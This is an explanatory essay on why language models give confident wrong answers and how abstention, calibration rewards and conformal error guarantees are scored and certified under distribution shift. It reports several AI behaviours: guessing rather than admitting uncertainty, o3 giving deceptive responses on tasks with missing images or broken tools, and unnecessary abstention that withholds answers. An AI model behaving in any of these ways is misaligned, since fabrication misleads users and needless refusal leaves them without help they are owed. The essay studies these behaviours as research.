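Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong, whereas if it says "I don't know", it gets 60 right and none wrong. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives the model a higher score for guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes confident falsehoods mainly to benchmarks that reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its grading guide suggests that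 an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

The paper also argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, produces some of these falsehoods even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but developers who choose between models by accuracy have a reason to prefer models that guess.

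OpenAI's SimpleQA results show why accuracy alone is not enough, since it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The shares of right and wrong answers below come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, and the rest are abstentions. The last two columns show what the score on 100 questions would be if each right answer gained 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1 or 3 points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
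|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse their order. At a penalty of 3 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini also outscores gpt-5-thinking, which answers far more questions correctly.

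The smaller model's abstentions were well chosen. If it had known as much as o4-mini and abstained on a random 52% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right. It got 22% right, so most of the questions it declined must have been ones it would have got wrong. But it was still wrong on more than half of those it answered, and at a penalty of 1 it would have done slightly better to decline them all. (Nobody had told these models about a penalty, so the scores describe their habits and not how well they can follow a scoring rule.)

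It is harder to establish how much leaderboards are to blame for guessing. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so a developer can accept a small loss on one benchmark. Training rewards often use the same right-or-wrong scoring as leaderboards, and experiments on them give more direct evidence about the effect of that scoring.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

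The paper's remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. The instructions state a confidence target $t$ and these scores: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if $p$, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target $t$, so the model should answer above the target and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for $t = 0.75$. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy.

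This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1/(1-t)$ points. Putting these losses into Chow's formula gives a threshold of $t$.

The rule removes the reward for guessing, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose the target is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model estimates that it has a 0.8 chance of being right on each question. By that estimate, answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per question, so the model answers. If the questions are of a new kind and it is right only 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question. A model that was well calibrated on those questions would abstain and score 0.

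Underconfidence also lowers a model's score. At the same target of 0.75, a model with 0.7 confidence abstains, and if it would have been right 90% of the time, it gives up an average of 0.6 points per question. Miscalibration doesn't affect the score when the model's confidence and its true chance of being right are on the same side of the target. For example, a model with 0.99 confidence and a 0.8 chance of being right still makes the right choice by answering.

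*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the desired behaviour behavioural calibration, which means that at every confidence target, the model answers only when it is at least that likely to be right. Researchers can check this without asking the model to state its confidence. They can take the questions it answers at a target of 0.5 but declines at 0.75, and measure what share of those answers are right. If the model is behaviourally calibrated, the share should be between 50% and 75%.

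The question has to state the confidence target because a cautious model does best when mistakes are heavily penalised and a bold one does best when they carry no penalty. If the penalty is unstated, a benchmark partly measures whether the model happens to share the benchmark makers' tolerance for risk. A single model can do best at every penalty if the target is stated. The paper proposes adding such targets to established benchmarks, arguing that developers will probably keep optimising for those scores even if separate hallucination tests exist.

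### What models do when they know the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in the successor to that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They stated each target $t$ as a reward, giving full credit for a right answer, a share $t$ of the credit for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentives as the penalty, and the *Nature* paper converts between the two.

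All four models abstained more often as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the target, so at a target of 0.9, more than one in ten of each model's answers were wrong.

Those answers show overconfidence if the models were trying to follow the rule, but a model could also fail by misjudging when the rule tells it to answer, and the score alone can't rule that out. SimpleQA is filtered for difficulty, and the same models might stay above the target on easier questions. All four models came out in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues used default settings without equalising cost, so the experiment provides little evidence about which company's model is best.

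The main question was whether the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard. The safeguard had the model write two independent answers and judge whether they agreed. The model gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Under ordinary accuracy scoring with no rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all the models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it.

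With the rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model was instructed never to abstain, so the team changed the safeguard to have it pick the better of its two answers. The improvement there shows the value of a second attempt, so only the results at penalties above zero show that the rule rewards abstention.

Penalties can be much higher than 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions no upper limit, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 frontier models that includes a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%, so even slight overconfidence lowers a model's score sharply. Faulty answer keys also matter more. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's are wrong, and a benchmark with that error rate could give a perfect model a negative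 score.

### Questions that nobody could answer

SimpleQA's questions all have answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled a test of the other case from 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions. They sort the questions that call for abstention into six groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training, where its information may be out of date
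- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion
- questions with a missing fact, such as the dog's weight
- questions where it is unclear what the user wants to know

The out-of-date questions are an exception, because someone with current information could answer them. The team made some of the questions with missing facts by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't get a perfect result by always abstaining.

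Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem with the question, expressing uncertainty, or answering only the part that has an answer. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure is recall, which is how often the tested model abstained when it should have.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 barely improved on average from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, although an increase that large usually makes a model much more accurate.

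Training models to reason made them worse. The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which their developers had made them, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem they had made up. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed flat or got worse. (OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.)

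The team tested the Tülu 3 models, which are public at each stage of their training, and the results help locate the cause. Learning from example replies and from human preferences generally improved abstention, though not on questions with missing facts. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct results, reduced abstention. This fits the argument about guessing, because an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer. That explanation remains a hypothesis, since a stage of training changes more than the reward.

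The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. This suggests that part of the problem is that models don't abstain even when they register doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though they doubt that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

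### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI measured recall on AbstentionBench at 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking, the newer model. So gpt-5-thinking still answered 47% of the questions on which it should have abstained.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as a question about an image that wasn't there, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI then ran tests much closer to this training. When it removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

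The failure rate on AbstentionBench fell from 56% to 47%, a much smaller improvement than on the missing-image test. The model may have learned to recognise the kinds of impossible task it was trained on, and applied this less to false premises or unclear questions. OpenAI's figures can't confirm that, because the two models also differ in other ways and the tests define failure differently. But a developer who looked only at the missing-image test would have expected a much larger improvement on AbstentionBench.

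### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for stating how likely it is to be right. CALIBER, from the experiments on controlled shifts, belongs to this family. An earlier and simpler version comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

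where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while stating a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.36. In general, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being right gets an expected reward of $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

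Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Even with the first term, that strategy can score higher than a real attempt if the Brier score is replaced by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

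Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with a set of paragraphs from which they had removed none, one or both of the relevant ones. They tested it on similar questions and on six other data sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In a second experiment, they trained on mathematics and tested on five other sets. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE):

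| Method | HotpotQA | Six other sets | Mathematics | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a second model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved calibration on the training task and made it worse everywhere else. Anyone who measured calibration only on HotpotQA or on mathematics would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the training affected other questions. Training with a calibration reward roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets compared with the untrained model, without reducing accuracy on them. But the resulting model's expected calibration error was still seven times as high on the six other datasets as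 on HotpotQA. The paper acknowledges that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high.

Training with the calibration reward lowered calibration error more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. That instruction lowered the ordinary model's ECE on the six sets only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the reward had an ECE of 0.26 even when told to skip the analysis.

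Ranking quality declined much less than calibration did. The model trained with the calibration reward had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 on the six other datasets.

After training on mathematics, a variant that had first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest calibration error on the five other sets, at 0.18. But its accuracy on those sets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without the examples.

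These experiments didn't ask the models to abstain. If a model used its stated confidence to follow a scoring rule, an average gap of 0.21 could turn an expected gain into a loss, as the similar gap between 0.8 and 0.6 did in the example above. Some of the errors would be harmless because they wouldn't move the model's confidence across the target. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, so the approach is still being developed.

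### Unnecessary abstention

A model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. More abstention can therefore make a model look safer while it withholds answers people need. A benchmark that reports only errors, or only recall on unanswerable questions, can't show when this happens.

AbstentionBench measures unnecessary abstention by precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues found it generally high, and their system prompt didn't reduce it significantly. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 4% of answerable ones:

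| 1,000 questions | Appropriate abstentions | Unnecessary abstentions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half unanswerable | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| Deployment, 5% unanswerable | 30 | 38 | 44% |

The model behaves the same way on each kind of question in the test and in deployment, and recall is 60% in both. But in deployment, most of its abstentions are on questions it should have tried to answer. The rate of abstention on answerable questions, here 4%, is a better guide to what users would lose, as long as their answerable questions resemble those in the test.

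Even that rate doesn't show whether an abstention was unnecessary. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right year for a treaty, declining is sensible when mistakes matter, even though someone else could answer the question. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, which had declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions came with a scoring rule. It had presumably been withholding some right answers, which it gave once the instructions told it to guess. If o4-mini's accuracy stayed near 24%, GPT-5-mini could have passed it by getting only about one in twenty-five of the declined questions right, and few users would want guesses that unreliable mixed in with its other answers.

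A flat refusal is the least helpful way to abstain. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog, a model can help more by asking the dog's weight or by explaining how to calculate the dose from it. AbstentionBench counts all of these responses as abstention, while SimpleQA's questions leave little room for a partial answer. The same abstention rate can therefore leave users with very different amounts of help.

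### From benchmarks to users

The experiments by Kalai, Kirichenko, Damani and Abdaljalil and their colleagues all use test sets, so they don't show that abstention learned on benchmarks carries over to deployment. Errors on ChatGPT-like prompts fell between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, but that drop could have other causes. To show that abstention carries over, someone would have to find out how a model would have answered the questions it declined in real use.

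Users also rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Even a model that followed every stated confidence target perfectly would have to infer from an ordinary question whether the person needs 50% confidence or 99%. A benchmark that states the target in the prompt doesn't test that ability.

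## Can an error-rate guarantee survive a change of inputs?

Suppose a developer fixes a confidence threshold, checks 300 answers that pass it and finds no errors. If the true error rate among such answers (the selective risk) were 1%, the probability of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the selective risk is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this 95% limit as $3/n$ when there are no errors in $n$ answers.

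With three errors in 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer errors only 5% of the time.

The limit holds only if the developer fixes the threshold before looking at the 300 answers. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps one with no errors may have been lucky. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among all the thresholds. Another is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, but an unlucky early failure ends the search.

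The limit also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the 300.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one, a frequency called set coverage. In the common "split" version, the developer scores labelled examples that the model didn't train on by how badly the model did on each, for instance 1 minus the probability it assigned to the right option. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

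The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new one is equally likely, as it is when all 100 are drawn independently from one distribution. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the sets are larger.

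If the new inputs differ, the ranks are no longer equally likely. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that predict a range for a number, such as the strength of concrete. The ranges were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. On matched data, the conformal methods' ranges did so at least 94.6% of the time on each of seven data sets. The paper also tested all 12 methods on harder cases, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data. There, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave one, conformal or not, contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

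Even on matched data, set coverage doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains a single option. Out of 1,000 questions, 500 get a single option, and 80 of those are wrong. Of the other 500 sets, 20 miss the right answer. Set coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the selective risk is 80/500, or 16%.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces "the set missed the right answer" with any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. It keeps the expected loss below a target, again assuming exchangeability. For a system that can abstain, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled questions and a target of 5%, the developer would pick the lowest confidence threshold that lets through at most 49 wrong answers.

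The guarantee keeps wrong answers below 5% of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong. The method can't use selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, as the loss without further work, because it can rise as the threshold rises. This happened for one group in the celebrity photos that Jones and colleagues studied.

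Both conformal guarantees are also averages over the labelled examples a developer might draw. A particular developer may have an expected loss of 6%, as long as others have one below 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound instead gives each developer a 95% chance that the error rate is below the stated limit.

### How the limit loosens under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the model's chance of being right on each input stays the same. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common input $x$ is among accepted inputs in use as among accepted inputs in testing. Then

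$$\text{risk}_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test, accepted}}\bigl[\,w(x)\,(1 - r(x))\,\bigr] \le B \times \text{risk}_{\text{test}},$$

where $r(x)$ is the chance of being right and $B$ is the largest value of $w$. If no accepted input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the limit of 1% becomes 10%.

The error rate can get that high. Suppose the model always gets one kind of question wrong and everything else right. If that kind makes up 1% of accepted questions in testing and 10% in use, the error rate rises from 1% to 10%.

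The old and new inputs have to be compared among those the system answers, so coverage (the share of inputs answered) affects the comparison. If a kind of question becomes five times as common among all inputs while coverage falls from 60% to 30%, it can become ten times as common among answered inputs.

An input that could never have appeared in testing has no finite ratio. If a developer knows that such inputs account for at most 5% of accepted answers, they can count all those answers as wrong. If the rest follow the test distribution, the limit on the error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Without a cap on either the ratio or the share of new inputs, the 300 flawless answers give no useful limit.

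### Reweighting by density ratios

The factor of ten assumes the worst case. A developer who knows the ratio for each input can do better by weighting each labelled example by its ratio, as in the exam-week calculation for the homework helper. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses these weights to compute the conformal cutoff and proves that set coverage then holds on the new inputs if the ratios are known exactly.

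Large weights reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a kind of question makes up 1% of 1,000 labelled examples but half of the questions in deployment. Its ten examples each get a weight of 50, while the other 990 get about 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 40, so the 1,000 weighted examples provide roughly the precision of 40 equally weighted ones.

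Conformal prediction abstains when the labelled examples that resemble a new input carry too little weight. No finite cutoff then reaches the target, so the method returns a range that includes every number. Lawal and colleagues found that weighted conformal prediction did this on 85% of points in their hardest tests. On the points it did answer, set coverage was generally close to the 95% target, but it was only 67% on the concrete data. Exact ratios led to abstention just as often as estimated ones, so the cause was a lack of relevant labelled data rather than poor estimates.

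A common way to estimate the ratios is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, the ratio for an input is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it came from deployment. The classifier must be well calibrated, especially when $p$ is near 1. A probability of 0.98 gives a ratio of 49, and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can double the ratio.

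Weighting benchmark questions to match deployment inputs is hard with text because almost every question is unique and a classifier can use many features to tell the two sets apart. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and complete, while chat messages contain typos, pasted emails and references to earlier messages. A classifier could separate the two almost perfectly using these features, even if they had little effect on whether the model answers correctly. Most benchmark questions would then get weights near zero, and a few would get very large ones.

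A developer can instead sort questions into a few topics and estimate one ratio per topic. That makes the ratios easy to estimate but assumes that nothing relevant changes within a topic.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), needs no ratios and makes no assumption about how the inputs change. It adjusts the sets after each outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used to build the set at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

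$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. Take a target of 0.10, a current value of 0.10 and $\gamma = 0.05$. After a miss, the new value is 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so the next set is larger. After a success, it is 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105, so the next set is slightly smaller. A miss moves the value nine times as far as a success, and the two balance when one set in ten misses.

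The proof is short. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The value can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes every option and can't miss, and above 1, the set is empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero. With the numbers above, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the inputs were.

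This guarantee controls only the long-run average error rate. A procedure could satisfy it by returning every option nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. It could also miss far more often on Mondays than on other days. Larger steps speed up recovery after a shift but make the set sizes fluctuate more.

The update also requires the outcome of every prediction, preferably before the next one. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility and election results, where outcomes become known without extra work. A chatbot developer would need someone to check each answer.

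A version for abstention could set $\text{err}_t$ to 1 only when the system gives a wrong answer, and raise the confidence threshold after each wrong answer. Abstentions would then need no checking. But the update would control wrong answers as a share of all questions, so if the system abstains a lot, selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) could still be several times the target.

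### Certify or refuse

An operator usually wants a system to keep errors low and still answer a reasonable share of questions. The method of Liu and colleagues lets the operator set a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage. It either certifies a threshold that meets both limits with 95% confidence or certifies none.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift and a known cap on the density ratio. The developer must also divide the inputs in advance into groups within which the ratio is constant. The error rate is checked on labelled test examples, reweighted by the estimated ratios. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is easier to check because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

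The team ran the method in 1,024 synthetic settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. With exact ratios, a version of it issued certificates in 583 settings, but with estimated ratios it did so in only eight. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but its rate of false certificates was significantly too high in 662.

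Estimating the ratios took a lot of data. In one setting with four groups, the version with exact ratios certified a threshold in every run once it had 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in other details, so not all of the 64-fold difference comes from estimating the ratios. With 1,048,576 examples, the version with estimated ratios certified a threshold in 72% of runs when there were eight groups and in none when there were sixteen.

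The operator also needs more labels as the required coverage rises. Halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest coverage possible at that error rate takes about four times as many labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on real text, using questions about Wikipedia passages as the source and questions about news articles as the target. They required at least 60% coverage with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 with each of Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

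Labels for the news questions later suggested that no threshold could have met the requirement. At an error rate of 10%, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even so, the simpler method had certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and the actual error rate was 27.8%. More data would not have helped, so the operator would have needed a better model or a looser requirement.

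The assumption about groups is hard to check. In a synthetic shift where the ratio varied within groups and error-prone inputs became more common, the method issued false certificates, and nothing in its output revealed the problem.

### A threshold for each regime

Many deployed systems face repeated changes, such as a new product, a new kind of customer or a new list of options. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a separate threshold for each known regime, meaning a stretch of inputs from one distribution. Its system is a language model that chooses from a list of options, such as which department should receive a support ticket. The system compares each input with examples from the known regimes and uses the threshold of the closest regime. For unfamiliar inputs, or after an alarm that the stream has changed, it uses a cautious threshold.

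The guarantee covers a regime only if the developer has labelled examples from it, and only with 90% confidence. For unseen shifts the team makes no such promise and reports how often the limit failed. They tested two Qwen3 models in nine shifted settings with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model:

| Model | Limit on errors | Shifted inputs answered | Average error rate | Tests over the limit |
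|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 10% | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters | 10% | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | – | 0 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters | 5% | 1.4% | – | 0 of 27 |

When the error limit was 5%, the system met it by answering almost nothing. Showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 45 answers with no errors, or a larger sample with few errors. The labelled sets contained 60 to 350 answers above each candidate threshold, so the observed error rate had to be below about 2–3% to meet this standard.

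The failures at 10% were clustered. Five of the larger model's six were in the same training run, because one threshold that is too low causes failures in several settings at once. An average over many deployments would therefore be a poor measure of the risk to a developer who uses a single threshold.

In the same comparison, set coverage did not reliably limit errors among answered inputs. The smaller model used standard conformal sets with a 10% target and answered only when the set held a single option. It answered 53.6% of shifted inputs, got 24.5% of those wrong, and exceeded the limit in 14 tests.

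Matching inputs to regimes contributed little. In a later analysis, the team took two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on data from two other shifts, and applied the stricter one to every input. This reduced the larger model's failures from six to two and its coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. They point out that they found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

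A separate test removed the right option from each question's list, so every possible answer was wrong. The system still answered about 60% of those questions. The question text was unchanged, so nothing in it looked unfamiliar.

Saeed and colleagues also retrained the models on new regimes and certified new thresholds with 160 labelled examples each. With errors limited to 10%, the smaller model answered 44.5% of one set of customer requests with 4.5% errors; under the old thresholds it had answered none. It still abstained on all requests from a bank's customers. On its original tasks it answered 64.5% of inputs with 11.6% errors, slightly over the limit even though the labelled examples matched those inputs. On financial tweets it answered about five of 400 and got two wrong.

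### A threshold for each group

If users differ more from each other than they change from one month to the next, the developer can certify a separate threshold for each group of inputs. A limit on selective risk that holds in every group also holds in any mix of those groups, as with multicalibration.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels. (Here "conformal risk control" means a Clopper–Pearson limit on selective risk, not the limit on expected loss described above.) The system tries a question's most specific group first. If the model's confidence is too low for that group, the system tries the broader groups, and it abstains if the confidence is too low for all of them.

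Researchers evaluated three models on 1,172 school science questions, using half to choose thresholds and the other half for testing. They repeated this with 500 random splits and set the error-rate limit at 10%.

| Model | One threshold: answered / splits over the limit | Group thresholds: answered / splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% / 11.0% | 47.8% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% / 9.0% | 47.5% / 0% |
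| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% / 9.4% | 8.4% / 3.0% |

With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in more than the permitted 5% of splits, even with matched data. The team attributes this to the small number of labelled questions. Their procedure also tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. When they changed the mix of groups, the single threshold failed in up to 47% of trials.

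Salem and colleagues acknowledge that, by the rule of three, no failures in 500 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. But the trials all reshuffle the same questions, so even that figure applies only to new splits of this question set, not to new questions.

A new mix of questions can still break the guarantee, because some questions are answered only under a broader group's threshold, and that group's error limit is guaranteed only for the old mix of the groups inside it. Each group also needs enough data. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a single group needs at least 29 answers, all correct. With five groups and a Bonferroni correction, each group needs 44.

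On a harder set with ten options per question, these models answered almost no questions under a 10% error limit or, in Llama's case, still exceeded the limit in at least one group.

### Buying labels when drift is suspected

Labelling some of the new inputs removes the need to guess how they differ from the old ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that monitors changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty. When these suggest a shift, the controller requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit is above a target, the system abstains or passes cases to people, and the controller schedules retraining or a return to an older model.

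If the target error rate is 20% and five of 50 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is just under 20%, so the system can continue. A sixth wrong answer would put the limit above 20%, and the system would have to stop. These limits apply to a single check, but the controller checks repeatedly, so it uses a wider margin that covers all its checks together.

The guarantee requires random sampling but no assumption about the type of shift. It would work for the shop with the new return period if whoever supplies the labels knows the new rule. But it limits the error rate over a recent window, so a sudden change can cause errors before the next labels arrive.

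The team tested the controller on three streams of images, with the target at 20% and labels arriving 50 steps late. They counted violations of the safety target:

| Method | Tissue images from several hospitals | Photos, sketches and paintings | Artificially changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without any action | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Abstaining on uncertain inputs | 14 | 27 | 19 |
| Controller without the error limit | 7 | 11 | 8 |
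| Controller with the error limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the hospital images, the full controller cost 24.6 units, compared with 18.7 without the error limit and 9.8 for abstaining alone. The team chose the prices, 0.05 units per label and 12 for retraining, so the comparison could be very different for a clinic that has to pay a pathologist for each label. The main results don't include how often the controller abstained, so we can't tell from them how much of its safety came from answering fewer inputs.

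### Assumptions, labels and coverage

The developer with 300 flawless answers wants to promise a 1% error rate in use even if some accepted inputs become ten times as common. One option is to collect about 3,000 flawless test answers, which would put the test error rate below 0.1%. Multiplying by ten gives 1%, as long as no input becomes more than ten times as common and the chance of error on each input doesn't change. Another option is to collect 300 flawless answers from a random sample of the new traffic. This needs neither assumption but has to be repeated whenever the inputs change. If neither option is possible, the developer can keep the promise only by having the system abstain on inputs for which the existing labels provide too little evidence.

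A looser limit requires far fewer test answers. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% instead of 1% takes 29 answers on matched data, all of them correct. A 10% limit may be enough for a system that suggests film titles, but a system that recommends doses of medicine would need a much tighter one and might have to abstain on most new kinds of question.

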